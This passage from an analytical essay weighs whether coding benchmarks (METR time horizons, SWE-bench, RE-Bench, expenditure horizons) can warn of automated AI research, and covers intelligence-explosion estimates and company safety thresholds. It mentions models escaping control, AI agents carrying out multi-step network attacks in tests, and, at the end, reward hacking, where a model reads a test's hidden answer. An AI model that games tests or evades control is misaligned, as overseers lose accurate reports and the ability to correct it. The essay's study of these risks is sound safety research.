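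These figures may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same years and some of the discoveries may have worked only because researchers had bigger machines to try them on. With chips held fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their own estimate to between 0.5 and 2. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which pushes them down.

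Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast an explosion might be. They write *r* as *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how much progress rises with more research labour and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). The average estimates are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

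A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord notes that in the standard theory *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, but the dates depend heavily on *λ*, which nobody knows well.

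Ord's main objection concerns how long each cycle of the loop takes. If every generation of models takes three months to train, there are only four generations a year. However much each generation improves on the last, growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. This objection weakens the most extreme explosion scenarios more than it weakens the case for danger, because vaccine factories and legislatures still could not keep up with four enormous jumps a year.

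A fizzle could also be dangerous. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought estimates that this roughly matches today's yearly progress from all sources, including new chips, but it would come when AI could already do all the work of AI researchers.

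The evidence makes an explosion a serious possibility but is too thin to make it the expected outcome. The argument also assumes full automation, so it gives developers a reason to watch for AI that can do a researcher's whole job, but doesn't directly apply to AI that can only write the researcher's code.

### Indirect harm and direct harm

The strongest reason to rank biology and hacking higher than faster AI research is that they can hurt people in fewer further steps. The table compares Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons with OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and self-improvement.

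| | Novel weapons | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help | Carry out AI research without people |
| What must still happen before anyone is harmed | A well-funded team makes and releases the weapon | Someone aims the model at a target, or it attacks without instructions | The research produces a more dangerous model, which someone then misuses or which escapes control |

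The lower thresholds show the same contrast. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it can give novices real help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the High level for self-improvement if it is roughly equivalent to a good research assistant, which does not itself hurt anyone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says models below that level are not scary in the self-improvement category.

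The evidence is also stronger for the direct harms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI (2026) has rated Critical for cybersecurity. By contrast, IFP finds only limited evidence that automation is accelerating AI capabilities in general. It also defines "serious risks" as acute threats such as cyber and biological attacks, so faster research counts as serious largely because it would bring those attacks sooner.

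A threshold for AI research ability could give developers time to prepare safeguards before a dangerous model arrives. If faster research produces a model that can help make a pathogen, the biology threshold should catch it, and that is enough as long as the biology tests keep up and the safeguards are ready. But Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the measures they recommend need more than two years of preparation, so a biology test that is first triggered when the model arrives would leave too little time. The biology and cyber tests would also fail to detect that a company had lost track of how its agents train their successors, because that can happen without any model being good at biology or hacking.

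Faster AI research would also speed up work on protections against its risks. IFP reports that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. It proposes that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work, stronger defences and wider use of existing models.

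How far that works depends on which kinds of work AI accelerates most. Ord expects that it would speed up new capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many recent gains to training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and doubts that these gains carry over to the other skills that self-improvement needs. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely. But his argument also supports Ord's worry, because much of safety research is hard to check too. No program can mark a model's hidden goals right or wrong, for example. A partial speed-up could therefore favour the work that is easiest to score, and the 97% result came from a problem on which researchers could measure performance.

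So premise 1 holds in a limited form. Automated research deserves its own threshold and earlier preparation because it shortens the time available for every other safeguard and can weaken oversight by itself. This doesn't mean a developer should worry less about a model that can help make a pathogen today. The companies' documents roughly reflect this view. OpenAI tracks self-improvement alongside biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic recommends similar security against theft for novel weapons and for automated research.

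### Coding as the basis of hacking

Coding might also matter because hacking is partly a programming skill. To find and exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out how it behaves and often write more code. If the two abilities are nearly the same, a coding threshold could guard against hacking even if automated research never became dangerous.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how quickly AI models are improving at cyber tasks and at software engineering. It uses time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering,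 which AISI describes as related to cyber but broader. At those rates, the cyber horizon grows about sixfold in a year and the software horizon about sevenfold.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the cyber trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were the start of a new trend. Its tests were nearly too easy to measure further improvement. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved almost all of them even with a tight limit on how much text they could generate.

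The match between 4.7 and 4.2 months shows only that both abilities have been rising at similar speeds. General improvements in models would produce the same pattern. Justifying a coding threshold as protection against hacking would require evidence that coding ability rises first, or that a model's coding score predicts its hacking ability better than a hacking test does. AISI compared only growth rates, on slightly different sets of models, so its results can't establish either.

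OpenAI's experience with Astra gives little sign that coding ability advances before hacking ability. The company reported advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity from the same few days of testing, so the coding results gave no earlier warning. It cited both sets of results, along with expert assessments, when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. But it defines that level in terms of attacks on hardened systems, without mentioning coding skill.

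Direct tests also measure hacking itself, the ability a developer is concerned about. AISI had models attack simulated company networks, starting from inside them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, so the results don't show how the model would perform against a well-run bank. They are still much better evidence of hacking ability than a score for repairing software.

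The comparison therefore supports a cyber threshold and frequent cyber testing. A coding threshold would impose safeguards on models that write good business software but can't break into anything, and it could miss a specialised hacking model that is mediocre at ordinary programming. A sudden jump in coding scores is a good reason to rerun the cyber tests early, but the choice of safeguards should depend on the cyber results.

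## How much of AI research is software engineering

The case for giving coding special weight depends mainly on its role in AI research, because direct tests measure hacking better than a coding score does. Premise 2 contains two separate claims about that role, that coding makes up most of the work and that it is the part AI has to take over first.

The share of researchers' time spent coding doesn't determine whether a coding test would give advance warning that AI can do the whole job. Suppose coding takes up only a fifth of their hours. An AI system still can't run its own experiments until it can write the code for them, so it would have to master coding before it could do the whole job. Now suppose coding takes up four-fifths of the hours, but models learn to choose good experiments in the same month that they master coding. A coding test would then give no advance warning.

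Showing that coding is most of the work in AI research would require records of how researchers spend their time or, better, of which tasks delay their results. The claim that coding comes first needs evidence that coding ability improves before the other abilities research requires, and some idea of how long before. If coding is most of the work, a coding score roughly measures how much research AI can do, which might justify a full threshold. If coding ability only improves first, it could serve as an early-warning trigger, as long as the other abilities arrive late enough to leave time for preparation.

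### The argument that research is mostly engineering

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) that a great deal of AI research is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". His examples of research work are finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces to the models. He asks readers to assume the claim and doesn't try to prove it, but he gives some reasons for it. He says that most efficiency gains come from many small and medium improvements to architectures, training data and tools. He adds that company executives have said for years that the distinction between research and engineering is false, and that OpenAI gives both kinds of staff the same job title.

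Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 look for new methods. Both groups spend much of their time writing code for experiments. But he concedes that models often failed entirely to come up with interesting hypotheses. He answers that they may not need great ideas if a brilliant human researcher can have many automated juniors test hers. He also thinks the internal politics of dividing up computing power would be much harder to automate than coding.

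Even with ten times as many researchers, Ball is unsure how much faster AI would improve. He starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods let the same computing power achieve about four times as much each year. With ten times the researchers, Ball considers yearly gains of fortyfold, which he thinks unlikely, eightfold and 4.8-fold. Because yearly gains multiply, a fortyfold gain is about 2.7 times the normal pace, an eightfold gain 1.5 times, and a 4.8-fold gain only 1.1 times. So on Ball's figures, ten times as many researchers might not double the pace at which methods improve.

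In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes most progress in AI as a loop. Researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Clark calls most of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Ideas like the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, are rare. Much other research involves running known experiments with different settings, and AI can choose the settings too. Clark adds that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take only a few hours each, and models could already do tasks of that length when he wrote in May.

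He thinks AI can automate perhaps all of AI engineering, but says it isn't yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. He still sees a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. One reason is that even an uncreative system could keep improving itself through routine work, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

Clark's loop plausibly describes where most of the effort goes, but most of the progress may come from occasional ideas like the transformer. If one such idea is worth years of routine fixes, a company could automate 99% of its effort and still have to wait for the next one. Neither Clark nor Ball offers records of how researchers spend their time. Clark relies mainly on public benchmarks, and he helped found a company that sells coding models.

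### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model whose first milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People might still do some coding at that point, because the definition depends only on which loss would hurt the company more.

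The Superhuman AI Researcher comes after full coding automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's scenario *AI 2027* follows the same order. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises the scenario as a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence in one year.

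The forecasters chose this order when they built the model, so its output can't confirm that coding comes first. Their experience does show how hard it is to tell from coding tests when even the first milestone is near. For a while they relied on METR's time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to manage at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Partly as a result, his median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

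By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no gain, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if the uplift were 1.5 and the gain doubled every six months, the uplift would reach 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half.

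In November the group changed its forecast again. All of the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and was not prompted by a coding result. The forecast date for the superhuman researcher is now earlier than the date Kokotajlo gave for the Automated Coder in April. A company that planned its safeguards around his April forecast would have expected far more time than it now seems to have.

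### How researchers divide their own work

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and 17 expected models to get better at programming first, then work more autonomously, and eventually make scientific discoveries. One researcher said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". The interviewers also asked what milestones to watch for, and coding was the most common answer, given in eight interviews.

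But fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought models could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Field and colleagues also describe two earlier interview studies, with eight and five researchers, that focused on bottlenecks and forecasts. Interviews like these can show how researchers categorize their work, but a few dozen can't establish how many hours each category takes.

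More recent interviews at OpenAI suggest that the ability to generate research ideas may follow coding ability quickly. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff credit people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but say that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticise the agents' research judgement, though one researcher has "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas will last. This fits the view that coding ability comes first, but suggests that it could give only months of warning.

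There is no good measurement of how much of AI research is coding. Standard job statistics describe a computer scientist's tasks too vaguely to help, for example as analysing problems to develop solutions. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, therefore proposes a list of more than 60 tasks involved in frontier AI research. It sorts them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and software, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Coding is central to the building phase and plays some part in most of the others.

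*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses these phases to classify what OpenAI's coding agents produce. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more code, but also much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the output.

OpenAI counted tokens, so these shares don't show how researchers divide their time. A program can take thousands of tokens, while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. The count also leaves out everything researchers do without an agent.

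Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing a model's share of research, because it weights tasks by how long they take people. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. By then Claude was writing most of the company's code, so writing the code for a project must be much less than doing the project. Some of the gap may come from the definition of leading, and the 26% figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Still, the gap is evidence against treating a model's share of the code as its share of the research.

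### Uneven success within engineering

Even within engineering, agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI published figures on this in November in its second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

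Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of the work of writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. Writing that code is the task that most obviously counts as software engineering, whereas monitoring is more about noticing problems and working out their causes.

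Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports this as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That probably overstates the problem, because the 75% can include tasks an agent finished with a person's help. Even so, the gap of 54 percentage points between the two kinds of task is too large for a single coding score to describe. Two models with the same average could be useful for different parts of a research project, and a developer that looked only at the average wouldn't know which parts still needed people.

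The average success rate can also rise without any model improving. Suppose a company at first gives its agents only tasks on serving code, then switches to 39 monitoring tasks for every 61 serving tasks. At OpenAI's success rates for the two kinds of task, the average would rise from 25% to 46%, nearly as large an increase as OpenAI measured between March and October. OpenAI's real mix was surely more varied, and better models probably explain much of its increase, but the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

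Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to AI agents. If they do the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong themselves, the success rate on delegated tasks will be higher than it would be across all their work. A threshold based on coding would therefore need separate scores for several kinds of engineering, measured on a fixed set of tasks that researchers had not picked for their chance of success.

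### What faster coding adds up to

The team with the new training method spends 36 of its 60 hours on implementation. By Amdahl's law, making coding ten times faster would speed up its work overall by a factor of about 2.2, and the factor could not exceed 2.5 however fast coding became. These figures depend heavily on how much of the work is coding.

| Coding's share of researchers' time | Overall speedup if coding is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if coding is instant |
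|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Raising coding's share of the work from 60% to 80% speeds up the team more than making its coding instant, so the definition of coding matters a lot. If coding includes launching experiments, monitoring them and debugging, as Ball and Clark seem to assume, its share could be very high. If it only means writing programs to a specification, both the share and the possible speedup are lower. Coding tests mostly measure this narrower skill, so a high score doesn't justify using a figure from the bottom of the table.

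Tenfold is also a generous assumption for work that agents often can't finish alone. Suppose a task takes a person three hours without an agent. She spends fifteen minutes briefing an agent and checking the result, and when the agent fails she has to do the whole task herself. At a success rate of 79%, the average task takes her about 53 minutes, so she works 3.4 times faster. At 46% she works 1.6 times faster, and at 25% only 1.2 times. If the team did all of its implementation 1.6 times faster, its work as a whole would go only 1.3 times faster.

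A person can often rescue a stuck agent with a hint, so the real gains are probably larger. OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. OpenAI's staff also seem to value the agents more highly than this calculation suggests. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. Taken literally, that means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, a labour uplift of about 1.7. This is a guess about an imaginary trade, so it only roughly supports any figure.

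The best objection to the Amdahl calculation is that it holds the mix of work fixed. When coding takes less time, researchers do more of it. They build tools they had no time for before, or test five versions of an idea instead of arguing over which to try. Suppose the team switches to code-heavy projects and splits its 60 hours evenly, with 30 for taste and 30 for directing AI that codes ten times faster than people. That coding would have taken 300 hours by hand, so the same output would have taken 330 hours without AI, or 5.5 times as long.

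That doesn't make the team 5.5 times as productive, since it would never have written most of that code by hand. But it could have kept its old projects and finished them 2.2 times faster, so if it chose its new mix of projects well, its productivity rose at least that much. The gain is between the two figures and could be well above the supposed limit of 2.5. There are signs of such a shift at OpenAI, where experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so faster coding may not be the main cause.

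The change in the mix also affects how much further progress in coding speeds up the team. Doubling the speed of AI coding again makes the team only 7% faster if it keeps its old projects, but 33% faster if it takes on the code-heavy ones. Coding ability can therefore keep mattering long after the point where the simple calculation implies it would stop. But taste now takes up half of the team's hours, up from 40%, even though the team chose work that needs less of it. OpenAI expects the same thing on a larger scale, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks.

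## What coding and ML-engineering tests show

Even if coding is only part of AI research, a company could still use it as a warning sign, as long as it can measure coding ability early and reliably. Premise 3 is that it can. This used to be the easiest of the four premises to accept, because a computer can mark code automatically, but by late 2026 many of the tests had become too easy for the best models.

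### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The version METR used until autumn 2026 is based on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds' work to more than 16 hours, and each has clear instructions and an automatic check of the result.

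METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

It then runs the model about six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *h*, the curve has the form

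chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, who introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a *b* of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 64% of five-hour tasks, 36% of twenty-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

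A ten-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for ten hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

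Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months, so horizons now grow about eightfold a year instead of a little over threefold. The table shows METR's estimates for three recent models. Its last column converts the width of each error range into months of progress, assuming a four-month doubling time.

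| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence range | Width of the range, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20 hours | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 11 |

A company with a 16-hour threshold could not have told from these figures whether Opus 4.6 was well above the threshold or at less than half of it.

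### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The suite has very few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With so few tasks to separate strong models, one badly written task or lucky run can shift the estimate by hours.

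Small choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the faster trend, noticed that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon jumped while its 80% horizon stayed close to the earlier trend. That could be noise, or the model may have got better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable.

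Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. At $150 an hour, timing three people on a 160-hour task would cost METR $72,000, and twenty such tasks would cost about $1.4 million. Each attempt would also take a month of full-time work, during which the time horizons of the best models grow by nearly a fifth.

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that time horizons make sense for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but a project that takes one person six months is usually a collection of shorter jobs. If a model can do each job and keep good records, it may be able to finish the project without any new skill. A small rise in ability could therefore produce an enormous rise in the measured horizon, which would make a threshold at, say, 500 hours almost meaningless. One of her colleagues has proposed using the calendar time a large team would need, since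 that shows how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty, even among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

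The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects every task equally doesn't change it. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

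A fixed threshold depends on the level, not the trend. A 2.3-fold error in the level equals nearly five months of progress.

### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench tests software engineering on 2,294 real bugs and feature requests, collected in 2023 from twelve public Python projects. The model receives the original report and the code from before a programmer fixed the problem, then writes its own fix. The benchmark checks that the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else. SWE-bench has no timed human baseline, although programmers had already solved every problem. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved about 2%.

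In 2024 OpenAI asked programmers to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench and released 500 of those that remained as SWE-bench Verified. The programmers judged that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The best score rose from about 64% in the spring of 2025 to 75% that August, according to a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 94% for Claude Mythos Preview the following April. At that level, the remaining failures may be due as much to faulty problems as to the model's limits. The problems also come from public projects, so models may have seen some of the fixes in training. A near-perfect score mostly shows that a model can do tasks that take an engineer less than an hour, which METR's time horizons had already shown.

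Models have also improved quickly on harder successor benchmarks. When Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes across more files, in September 2025, the best model solved about 23% of the tasks. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved about 78%. Better tools around the model may explain some of that rise, but a company that had set a threshold at 50% would still have had to replace it within a year.

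MirrorCode tests much larger coding jobs. In early results that METR reported in April 2026, agents completed some tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. At the time, the best model on METR's ordinary suite had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The main difference is that MirrorCode gives the model an existing program to imitate, so the model can check its work against the original any number of times. A model's coding horizon therefore depends heavily on how precisely the goal is specified, and a framework that sets a threshold in hours also has to specify the kind of task.

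People can still write tests that current models fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes one from November that covers eleven fields, including software engineering and AI self-improvement, on which the best model scores 12%. But a low score on a new test is of little use in a safety framework until someone works out which score would be dangerous.

### Tests of ML engineering

Three other tests cover the engineering that AI companies do on their own models. All three appeared within about six months of each other, and their first results are now out of date.

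| Test | What the model has to do | Human comparison | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (METR, November 2024) | Seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster on a chip or predicting good settings for a large training run from small ones | 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each | Best agents scored four times as high as experts in two hours; experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 |
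| MLE-bench (OpenAI, October 2024) | 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset | The contests' own leaderboards | OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 17% of contests |
| PaperBench (OpenAI, April 2025) | Reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the authors' code, graded on 8,316 separate points | People with or studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41% on three of the papers in 48 hours | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on all 20 papers; OpenAI's o1 scored 27% on the three |

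RE-Bench is the most informative of these tests for a threshold on automated research because it compares models and experts at several time limits. Agents progressed quickly at first by trying many small changes but then ran out of useful ones, while the experts started slowly and kept improving. A comparison at eight hours alone would have made the two look about equal. It would have missed that only the experts kept improving, which is the difference that matters most for research projects lasting weeks.

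MLE-bench has a larger but less useful human sample, since Kaggle contestants had different amounts of time and many were amateurs. The contest organisers had already chosen the problem, prepared the data and decided how to score the answers. PaperBench requires more independent work, including setting up experiments from a written description, but the original researchers had already found an idea worth testing.

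Models have improved a great deal since these tests appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic still used tests of this type in their system cards, the reports they published with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In many of these tests, a model passes if it reaches the score that a person typically reaches in a fixed number of hours. A pass doesn't show how far ahead the model is, or whether the person would overtake it with more time.

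These tests are also less independent of METR's time horizons than they look. Some of the longer tasks in METR's suite are RE-Bench problems, so a model's high scores on both partly reflect its performance on the same problems.

### Comparing agents and experts by cost

In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to avoid the pass mark. It compares what agents and human experts achieve for the same money, including the cost of computing power for experiments. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which agents achieve more than the experts and above which they achieve less.

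METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, which 4o4-ai describes as a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. The contest is tiny by commercial standards, but it resembles real training research. At least one technique invented for it, an optimiser called Muon, has since spread widely. By March 2026, contestants had cut the training time to about 86 seconds.

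Two prolific contributors told METR that a 1% improvement now took around 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then ran six agents starting from the March record, at a total cost of more than $10,000, and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from picking out lucky runs and vanished when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements.

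The table shows how a $3,000 horizon might arise. The human column uses METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1%, and the agent column is invented.

| Budget | Improvement by human experts | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 1.3% |

A company with $1,000 to spend should use the agent, but with $10,000 it would do much better to use the agent briefly and then pay people. Ten $1,000 runs would not bring ten times the gain, because most of them would find the same improvements. Cunningham (2026) had noticed this pattern in April, in *Expenditure on Agents*. For most tasks, agents either do the work more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

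The estimate is rough because it depends on two interviews and an AI judge's guesses about how long past contributions took. METR's agents also ran experiments wastefully, so computing power made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a cheaper setup would not change the horizon dramatically or find larger improvements. METR could not check whether the companies had trained their models on this contest. Such training would make the agents look better than they are.

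I find the study useful mainly because it measured agents against a program that skilled people had already spent two years improving, which is closer to an AI company's situation than a fresh exercise is. METR concluded that agents working alone were not having dramatic effects on this kind of progress. It did not test agents working with people, which is how companies mostly use them. Agents went from nothing to a horizon of up to $3,000 within about a year, so the July figure may already be out of date.

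### What the tests leave out

Most programmers spend part of the week finding out what somebody wants. Test-writers remove that step because automatic grading needs a fixed answer. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary paid work, and Kwa and colleagues found much lower success on the messier tasks in their suite. The tasks also involve no colleagues to consult and no changes to the requirements halfway through.

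Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough for other people to maintain. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. If a model scores 80% and maintainers reject half of its passing work, only 40% of its attempts are usable without changes. This somewhat understates the model's ability, since a human programmer would get the reviewer's comments and try again. But each round of comments takes time from someone who understands the code.

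METR's task lengths can overstate how long work on a large codebase takes engineers who already know it, because METR's human times come from people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers on a small set of real tasks. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take a company's own engineer one or two.

This helps to explain the gap between tests and company records that Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, correcting for how the two sides count hours would reduce the OpenAI gap to between two and seven times. Naam also estimated his benchmark figures from a general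 index of AI ability instead of measuring them directly, and they extend well beyond the task lengths that METR could test reliably. I think he is right that the benchmark horizons overstate what models do at work, but probably by much less than 33 times.

Other evidence also points to a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch AI needed done. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

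A developer relying only on test scores would probably warn of automated research too early. That error is tolerable for an early-warning trigger but much less so for a full threshold.

### Cheating, and models that suspect a test

Scores can also be wrong because the model cheats. If a trick earns the same reward in training as an honest solution, the model may learn the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a coding test, the model might find a way to see the hidden answer instead of solving the problem.

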